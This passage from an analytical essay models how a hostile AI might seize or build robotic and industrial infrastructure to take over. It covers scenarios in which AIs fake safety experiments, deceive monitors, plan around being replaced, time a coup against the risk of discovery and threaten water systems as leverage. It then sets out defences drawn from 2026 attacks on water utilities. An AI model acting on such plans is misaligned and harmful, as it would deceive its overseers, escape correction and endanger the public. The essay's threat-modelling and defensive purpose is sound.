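The model also assumes that both AIs grow at the same rate, although an AI that openly seized a million robots would probably have to grow without trade. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario in which AI takes over the world, estimates that a robot economy run by superintelligent AI would double in about a year by itself, and faster if it could trade with humans. Suppose trade makes a larger difference than that, so that an AI that kept its aims secret doubled its 1,000 robots every six months, while the one that had seized a million doubled them every two years.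 The secret AI would overtake the other after about six and a half years, when each had about ten million robots. It would reach a billion in about ten years, and the other AI would take about twenty.

Human industry may be growing too. An AI might start with a thousandth as many robots as people control and double its number every year. If the number people control doubles every fifteen years, the AI catches up in a little under eleven years. If that number doubles every two years, catching up takes about twenty years, and if it also doubles every year, the AI never catches up. An AI that started late would therefore have a strong reason to take machines from its rivals, which would increase its own stock and reduce theirs. If it had one robot for every hundred of theirs, capturing half of theirs would immediately make the two sides almost equal.

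### Capture a small set and grow from it

In the model, doubling the number of robots from 1,000 to 2,000 saves as much time as doubling it from 500,000 to a million. The first captures are therefore the most valuable, and an AI might do best to seize a few well-chosen facilities and build the rest.

A minimal set of infrastructure might consist of a data centre, a power plant, a robot factory and a few dozen robots about as capable as people. Few places have such robots yet, so acquiring this set would be much easier once AI is running more of the economy. Starting this small would also be slow. At one doubling a year, fifty robots would take about twenty years to become fifty million.

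People disagree about how many robots an AI would need to start with. One person thought that an AI with 10,000 robots and no humans would find it hard to survive for more than a few years and to eventually make new graphics processors, but Byrnes thought an AI could rebuild from two robots.

The size of the data centre depends on how much computing each robot needs. If the chips in a self-driving car are enough to control one, the data centre hardly matters. If each robot needed 10,000 graphics processors drawing 700 watts each, a thousand robots would need seven gigawatts, the output of several large nuclear plants.

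The researcher Carl Shulman, interviewed by Patel in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023), describes a "seed" that could regrow industry after a war. It would hold enough equipment to build the tools that build other tools, perhaps with something like a much better 3D printer. It could be less efficient than today's specialised supply chains as long as it made more parts than it lost to decay. But a seed that made new equipment worth 25% of its own value each year while 20% wore out would still take 14 years to double, and if 30% wore out, it would shrink. Shulman acknowledges that a seed would have to be very large unless the AI first developed new technology.

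With a working seed, an AI could also destroy factories that it would otherwise have needed to capture intact. Shulman argues that the threat of mutual destruction might not deter such an AI, because its aims could survive as long as some copies of it and a seed did. People could prevent this destruction most easily before the seed worked, while the AI was still buying unusual machinery and depended on a few large server farms that anyone could locate.

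People could also fill gaps in the starting set. Lee suggested in the Asterisk debate that an AI that needed only a thousand bodies could use robots that broke down every week and keep replacing them. Cotra added that once an AI needed only hundreds or thousands of humans, a small group of defectors or coerced workers could be enough for a takeover.

Clymer's short story *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* combines several of these ideas. An AI called U3 secretly takes over its developer's data centres, earns money online and sets up companies whose staff do not know who they work for. It hides industrial bases on every major continent, stocked with batteries, excavators, machine tools and weapons. It then starts a war between the United States and China, releases biological weapons, and recruits criminal groups and cults to work in the bases. Russia surrenders to it in exchange for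 vaccines. Other countries bomb the bases they can find, many of which are decoys.

U3 acts before people have automated the economy because other AIs are getting stronger every day. The dates of the story's early events have already passed, but the intervals between events still show how fast Clymer thought a takeover could happen. Seven months after the biological attack, 3% of people are alive. About two years later, U3 is building nuclear power plants, and by 2031 its robots outnumber its human workers.

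This is very fast. Clymer's figure for the summer of 2026 is one robot for every million people, so U3 would have inherited at most about 8,000 robots. If U3 had ten million human workers in 2031, the number of robots would have doubled about every five months. Binder got doubling times that short only for an economy redesigned around automation and not recovering from a nuclear war.

One reader objected that 3% of humanity could not keep the necessary industry running. Three percent is still about 240 million people, several times Cotra's guess of how many it takes to sustain today's AI systems. But they would be hungry and scattered, and few would have worked in a chip factory.

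Clymer warns that these guesses are probably far off. U3's plan could also fail at many points. Its developer could notice that U3 was faking safety experiments, laboratory workers could ask what they were making, or a satellite analyst could report an odd building site. A plan with ten such stages, each with a 90% chance of going unnoticed, would have a 35% chance of getting through all of them.

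### Win one country and build there

An AI that controlled a government could build its own infrastructure openly without that country's police stopping it. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes a version of this route that needs neither superintelligence nor molecular machines. The AI first gains power in one country with human help, for example by advising a puppet who wins an election, or through a staged coup. Robots then build more robots there, including humanoids to operate machinery designed for people. Finally, the AI attacks the rest of the world. The essay suggests that the building stage would take about a year and identifies chip factories as the main difficulty.

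A year is too short for most countries to build a large enough robot industry. According to the essay, that industry would have to grow to a size comparable to the whole world economy. To get there in a year, a country with 1% of the world's industry would have to double its industry 6.6 times, or once every 55 days. At one doubling a year, it would need more than six years, while China, with roughly 30% of world manufacturing, would need less than two.

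The countries that are easiest to capture may also be poor places to build. According to the essay, a secret adviser would suit North Korea, and a puppet candidate would suit a democracy such as the United States. Placing one adviser with a dictator might be easier than gaining control of a large democracy, but North Korea produces well under a thousandth of the world's output, which would have to double more than ten times to match the world's.

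According to the essay, the AI is most open to attack while it is building. The essay suggests putting the industry underground, which would hide it from satellites but rule out solar power on site. Hiding the construction would still be difficult, because each doubling requires about twice as much ore, electricity and transport. Building also gives other AIs time to win other countries, so the first AI might end up with an equally strong rival.

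Shulman told Patel that an AI might get a country's help without controlling it. After escaping from a leading country, the AI could offer its abilities to governments that were falling behind, in return for workers, server farms and factories. Patel doubted that any government would be stupid enough to help an AI build a robot army, though the AI might pretend to be a human group. Shulman answered that each government would worry that another might accept. The argument is plausible for a government that already feels threatened, but that government would own the buildings and employ the guards, and could take the technology and then turn off the servers. The AI would need to keep offering something valuable until it could defend itself.

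An open, lawful version might work better than a secret one. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers whether the country that leads in AI could come to dominate economically without attacking anyone or breaking international norms, but it leaves out whether other countries would respond with force. A commenter in a forum discussion of the paper thought that even a small nation could do it with a head start of years, or maybe months, provided that nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo. Those conditions are hard to meet when a country's neighbours can see that it will soon be stronger than all of them together. An AI with influence in several governments could make an embargo less likely without having to rule any of them.

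### Wait while humans build the robots

In *AI 2027*, the AI doesn't capture existing infrastructure itself or do most of the early building. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues wrote the scenario after about 25 tabletop exercises and present it as one of many possible futures. They considered 2027 the most likely year for AI to surpass humans at nearly everything, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

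In the scenario, an AI called Agent-5 is advising the American government in December 2027 and could plausibly attempt a coup, but decides against it because people could still "pull the plug". Instead it encourages an arms race with China. Both countries set up special economic zones where AI plans the factories and human workers build them, following instructions from smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of 2028 the zones are producing a million robots a month. The American and Chinese AIs then secretly agree to create a joint successor, which comes to see people as an obstacle to further expansion and kills nearly everyone in mid-2030.

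In the model, waiting has several advantages. The AI avoids losses from a struggle, its industry can trade with everyone, and human workers supply whatever the robots cannot. The machines it eventually captures are also a balanced set, because people have spent years making them work together. A faster industrial explosion makes taking over old machines less worthwhile, but it also shortens the wait for new ones. Forethought notes that it would let an AI overthrow humanity sooner, since many ways of doing so depend on new physical infrastructure.

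A million robots a month seems too many for 2028. That is twelve million a year, and production would have to double about every four months to reach it from the 16,000 humanoids of 2025. Denain and Rivière thought that making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 was possible but difficult. But the managers in the scenario are superintelligent, and some of the robots may not be humanoids. In the interview for Rodriguez, Kokotajlo expected superintelligent systems to create a robot economy within months.

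Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on the blog of one of the scenario's co-authors, credits the scenario with predicting the rapid rise of coding agents in early 2026. This success makes its software forecasts somewhat more credible, but it is little evidence about factories and none about what an AI would do with them.

Even a much slower build-up might be enough. If the zones made a million robots in January 2029 and their monthly output then doubled only once a year, they would have made about 30 million more by mid-2030, roughly the number of people in Cotra's guess. If each robot could do a worker's job, the AI might no longer need human labour.

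The plan works only if people trust the AI for long enough. In the scenario, a weaker AI and some human researchers find evidence in autumn 2027 that Agent-5's predecessor is working against its developer. A committee then votes 6–4 to keep using it. Kokotajlo and colleagues also wrote an ending in which people slow down at this point and remain in control. They think people probably had no plausible chance of staying in control after December 2027.

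Shulman also thinks the decisive loss would come early. If AIs had secretly taken over the computers that run and monitor them, people would keep receiving good reports while they built factories, robots and weapons. They might discover the problem only when their automated army disobeyed an order. The deception would work only if every AI that might raise the alarm joined the plot or lost control of its own computers. Competition makes people more likely to build the army. A country a year or two ahead of its rivals can hold back, but it may take the risk once they have nearly caught up.

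But an AI might be unable to wait. Shulman points out that it could be discovered, or that its developer could replace it with a newer model with different goals. If a developer replaced its model every six months, and each successor had an 80% chance of sharing the plan, the plan would have a 33% chance of surviving five replacements, which would take two and a half years. Agent-5's predecessor avoids this risk by designing its own successor, but an AI could do that only if people let it run much of the research.

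Agent-5 and its successor wait about 30 months. Suppose a coup would have a 50% chance of success at the start and a 95% chance after 30 months, when the AI would have millions of robots. If the risk of discovery is 1% a month, the AI has a 74% chance of going undiscovered for that long, so waiting gives it a 70% chance of success overall and is better than acting at once. If the risk is 3% a month, waiting gives it only a 38% chance, and acting at once is better. Closer monitoring could therefore provoke an earlier attack, but the AI would have far fewer robots to carry it out.

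## What helps humans keep or retake control of their machines?

Discovering an AI's plan helps people only if they can then take back the machines. Several features of existing equipment make this easier, mostly by accident. Staff can work many machines by hand, much of the equipment is old and varied, some of it has no network connection, and nearly all of it needs power and parts from elsewhere. Some of these features were tested in late July 2026, when hackers possibly working for Iran attacked American waterworks.

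### Switching to manual

In Braham, a Minnesota town of about 1,700 people, the hackers shut down the controls for the well and treatment plant. Staff isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes, according to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*. Residents never lost water, because the town's water tower usually holds enough for two days. In Plymouth, a city of about 80,000, officials found compromised programmable logic controllers (PLCs) at two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations. They disconnected the PLCs from the mobile network and ran everything by hand.

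The FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) found that the damage from cyberattacks on water utilities depended partly on whether staff could switch to manual operation. It says utilities in at least seven states reported incidents, including flooding and lost water pressure. Some places did worse than Braham, Minnesota, where a full tower holds about thirty times as much water as the town uses in 90 minutes. SecureWorld's *Coordinated Cyberattack Taps into Minnesota's Water Systems* calls the margin of safety narrow, which seems too gloomy for Braham.

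Staff will switch to manual control only if they know something is wrong. In Braham the problem was easy to notice because the pump had stopped. But The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that American agencies have also seen Iranian hackers alter a PLC's program so that equipment becomes unsafe while the operators' screens look normal. An offline gauge or a hand test of the water would reveal the problem if someone thought to check.

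Manual operation also takes a lot of labour. The waterworks in Cavendish, Vermont, has two operators (McLaughlin 2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*). If one of them had to be at the plant at all times, each would work 84 hours a week.

People cannot run a chip factory by hand because the work is too precise. They could still stop one, which would be enough to keep a captor from using it. Manual control therefore does most to protect simple services that people cannot go without, such as water and electricity.

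### Old and varied equipment

The FBI saw the July hackers tamper with only two series of PLC, both made by the American company Rockwell Automation. Waterworks that used another make escaped that attack, and the hackers could not reach those with no connected controllers. Brandon Huston, of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association, told McLaughlin that he had kept remote technology out of his system because securing it would cost too much.

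Using several kinds of controller protects a plant much better against capture than against disruption. If a plant has five kinds, and an intruder has an independent 80% chance of mastering each, the intruder has only a 33% chance of mastering all five. The chance of mastering at least one, which may be enough to stop the plant, is over 99.9%.

However, equipment is less varied than it looks, because different industries buy the same controllers. Robert Lee of Dragos told McLaughlin that he knew of victims outside the water sector. The FBI and EPA add that outside contractors had set up several victims' networks in similar ways, so a method that worked on one customer could work on the next. Forescout's inexpensive test with Claude suggests that AI also makes variety less of an obstacle. Old equipment is also vulnerable because manufacturers eventually stop fixing its flaws.

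### Networks kept apart

The July hackers mostly targeted controllers that anyone could reach over the internet, some of which still had their default passwords. Taking these controllers off the internet would be a cheap improvement. Some programmable logic controllers also have a key switch that blocks changes to the program until a person turns it.

In guidance written with CISA and other agencies, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) advises operators to prepare to cut their vital systems off from every other network. In its example, an imaginary electricity company closes its connections in stages. Remote workers lose access first, then office staff. The company next cuts the links between its office and control networks, then its less important links to other control systems, and finally isolates the vital systems completely. CISA's related programme, CI Fortify, began in May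 2026 and is meant to keep essential services running in isolation for weeks or even months, according to SecurityWeek.

The Australian agency considers physical isolation the most effective protection but warns that it has drawbacks. Staff must do by hand what connected computers did automatically, and the isolated software misses security updates. People also have to carry data in on portable drives, which can introduce malicious programs. Stuxnet probably reached Natanz this way. A company with hundreds of scattered sites may be unable to isolate them all, and in a crisis every operator would compete for the same fuel, chemicals and repair firms.

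Isolation works well against an AI that breaks in from outside. If the owner has instead put a plant under the control of an AI in a distant data centre, cutting the connection stops the AI's orders but leaves the plant without a manager. The plant can then keep running only if someone there still knows how to operate it.

### Cutting off power and supplies

People can also try to shut down a captured facility by cutting off its supplies, and how long this takes depends on what they withhold. A data centre that loses its electricity and fuel deliveries will stop once its diesel runs out, often within a day or two. Withholding spare parts takes much longer. If 8% of its chips failed each year, as a pessimistic reading of Meta's figures suggests, half would still work after eight years. Governments can freeze a company's accounts quickly, but the machines it has already bought will keep running.

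Cutting power to one building is a modest step if people know that the AI is there. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, considers what the United States could do about an AI that had spread around the world. It examines three drastic options:

- Nuclear explosions high above the Earth might damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. The effect on well-shielded computers is very uncertain, while the damage to power grids could be enormous. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for an attack.
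- Shutting down the internet would make it harder for the AI to spread and coordinate. But the internet has so many alternative routes that a complete shutdown is unlikely to work, and even a partial one would disrupt finance, public safety and industry. People would then have to remove the AI from its computers without using the internet to organise the work.
- Specialised AI programs could hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for computers. Nobody has shown that such programs would work, and they might get out of control themselves.

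Vermeer concludes that none of these is likely to be reliable, and that governments should plan together beforehand and focus on preventing such a situation. The paper assumes a very difficult case, in which the AI can function without human maintenance. An AI that still depended on human power workers would be easier to cut off from electricity.

Any large shutdown should meet Vermeer's test for the nuclear option, which is that it must hurt the AI more than it hurts the people fighting it. People are at a disadvantage because they constantly need water, heat and food. Braham's water tower holds a two-day supply, while a copy of an AI can sit on a disk for years. Americans produce more than $80 billion of goods and services a day, so a shutdown that stopped half of this would cost over $40 billion a day and also kill people. A government might reasonably hesitate to order a shutdown on uncertain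 evidence, and the AI could use the delay to spread further.

### Disruption as a threat

Because people depend on these services, anyone who can interrupt them has some power, even without being able to run them. An AI that could not operate a waterworks might still shut off pumps in a hundred towns and demand that people leave its data centres alone. It would not need raw materials, workers or customers to do this.

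Jake Braun, a former White House cyber official, told McLaughlin that Iran probably meant the July attacks to show that it could cut off water to military bases and data centres, and undermine Americans' trust in their government. American officials have also warned for years about Volt Typhoon, a group linked to China that has hidden inside infrastructure and could use its access in a war over Taiwan.

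An intruder usually has to demonstrate its power to be believed, which alerts its other victims. An AI with hidden access to 500 waterworks could keep more of that access after a demonstration by using a different method for each group of 50, though it would have to prepare ten attacks instead of one.

Sulmeyer's *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026) finds, as Maschmeyer does, that cyber operations have mostly fallen short of strategic expectations, though AI may change some of the reasons for this. Sabin's *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (2026) reports that the July attacks caused only limited disruption. But an enemy can bomb Iran's cities in retaliation, and an AI with copies in many countries might be harder to deter. It would still have to avoid cutting off the power and cooling water that its own computers use.

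People would also need to know who was threatening them. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their key needs was to work out who was responsible. In July 2026, experts suspected Iran within days, but more than two weeks after the attacks the US government had not officially named anyone. An AI that imitated Iranian methods could gain at least that much time, and perhaps start a war between its opponents.

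### Finding flaws and fixing them

AI is also finding exploitable software flaws much faster than before. By mid-November, the number of vulnerabilities recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, which would be about 1,400 of those recorded in 2026. An owner who knew which flaws to repair first could therefore postpone most of the repairs.

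Repairs are lagging behind the discovery of software flaws. Anthropic publishes a ledger of flaws that its models have found in open-source software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports VulnCheck's count of 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers. The ledger listed 37,966 findings in all, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It had gained nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes since September.

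At that rate, fixing the 4,866 would take about fifty years, but the ledger probably understates repairs. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that it omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. Some reports are also wrong or unimportant. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Anthropic acknowledges an earlier bottleneck in checking the flaws. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports over 29,000 possible flaws, of which people had been able to check only about 6,000.

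AI could write the repairs too, but it has been less reliable at this. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models to repair six serious, complicated flaws. The models seldom blocked every route of attack without also changing how the program behaved, and their repairs often passed the tests without removing the cause. Six difficult flaws are a small sample, and newer models may do better, but a repair that misses even one route leaves the program open to attack.

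Even a correct fix may take a long time to reach a power station. Mike Searight, a former chief information officer of Waco, Texas, told McLaughlin that the manufacturer has to certify the fix, that the plant may have to shut down while staff install it, and that sometimes no fix exists. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* argues that owners cannot install fixes on industrial systems within three days and would do better to take those systems off the internet. In POWER Magazine's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* (2026), the equipment maker Siemens Energy says that AI can exploit a flaw in 15 minutes, while utilities take months to recover. Siemens Energy sells to utilities, so it has an interest in giving this warning, but the slow pace of industrial maintenance is not in dispute.

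For small waterworks, the race matters less than these figures suggest, because the owner can change a factory password this afternoon.

### Help for the utilities

The United States has more than 150,000 water and wastewater systems, and many have no security staff. WaterISAC, which shares warnings about attacks, has about 400 members. Under President Biden, the Environmental Protection Agency tried to require basic precautions but withdrew the rule after states and industry groups challenged it in court.

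Other efforts in 2026 are mostly voluntary. Project Franklin, which Braun helps to run with the hacking conference DEF CON, sends expert volunteers to rural waterworks. Its organisers are also starting a Water Watch Center to help small utilities through the companies that already provide their security. Braun told McLaughlin that philanthropy could not pay for this for ever. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations might have only months to strengthen their defences, according to dpa-AFX's *AI Companies Warn Critical Infrastructure Has Only Months To Prepare For Cyberattacks* (2026). Visiting 150,000 water systems in that time would be impossible, since it would take about 29 years at 100 a week.

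AI could cover more of them. Anthropic offers free scans to open-source projects. With funding from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, Vanderbilt University and Braun's team are training AI agents to defend water systems in real time. Such agents might be the only affordable way to monitor a waterworks with two employees. But to stop an attack, an agent would need control of the pumps, or at least of the network. If thousands of utilities used the same agent, an AI that subverted it could reach all of them.

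The essay *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* gives a good reason to protect infrastructure even if developers also try to make AI safe. Defences that could stop a hostile AI at its target would work no matter who had built the AI or whether it was acting for itself or for a human criminal. But they would do little about an AI that infrastructure owners had willingly put in charge.

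### Which way is the balance moving?

People forget how to do work that machines do for them. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration advised airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, after it found an increase in handling errors. The Ukrainian grid companies recovered quickly from the 2015 cyberattack partly because their staff could still operate the substations manually. As those skills disappear, people become less able to keep or retake control of existing infrastructure. Whether the infrastructure also becomes more valuable to seize depends on who seizes it, since an intruder who relies on the staff loses their skills too, while an AI that can run the plant itself does not need them.

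Utilities with few employees operate equipment remotely to avoid travel, which lets intruders reach more of it and leaves fewer people on site to notice them. It also slows recovery. If two workers in Plymouth needed half an hour for each of the 16 sites, including the drive, they could switch them all to manual in four hours. At the same rate, ten workers with a thousand sites would need fifty hours. Remote operation therefore makes existing infrastructure easier to disrupt and somewhat more valuable to take over, though an intruder still cannot replace a broken pump remotely.

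People at a plant have an advantage over a hacker because they can work on the equipment by hand. General-purpose robots that can do jobs such as replacing a pump could weaken that advantage. If the owner replaces the workers with robots, a hacker who takes over the robots could make repairs, and could also turn a valve back after a person has closed it. Of these trends, this one does the most to make existing infrastructure worth taking over. Owners could limit the danger by giving the robots physical off switches and controlling them from a separate network.

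*Central control of fleets.* A manufacturer that can command all its machines can help people retake them. In 2022, thieves took about $5 million worth of farm machinery from a dealer in Russian-occupied Melitopol and shipped some of it to Chechnya, where they found that somebody had locked it remotely, making it nearly useless to them. But central control also makes the manufacturer a much more valuable target, because an AI that captured its servers could use the same system to lock out every customer.
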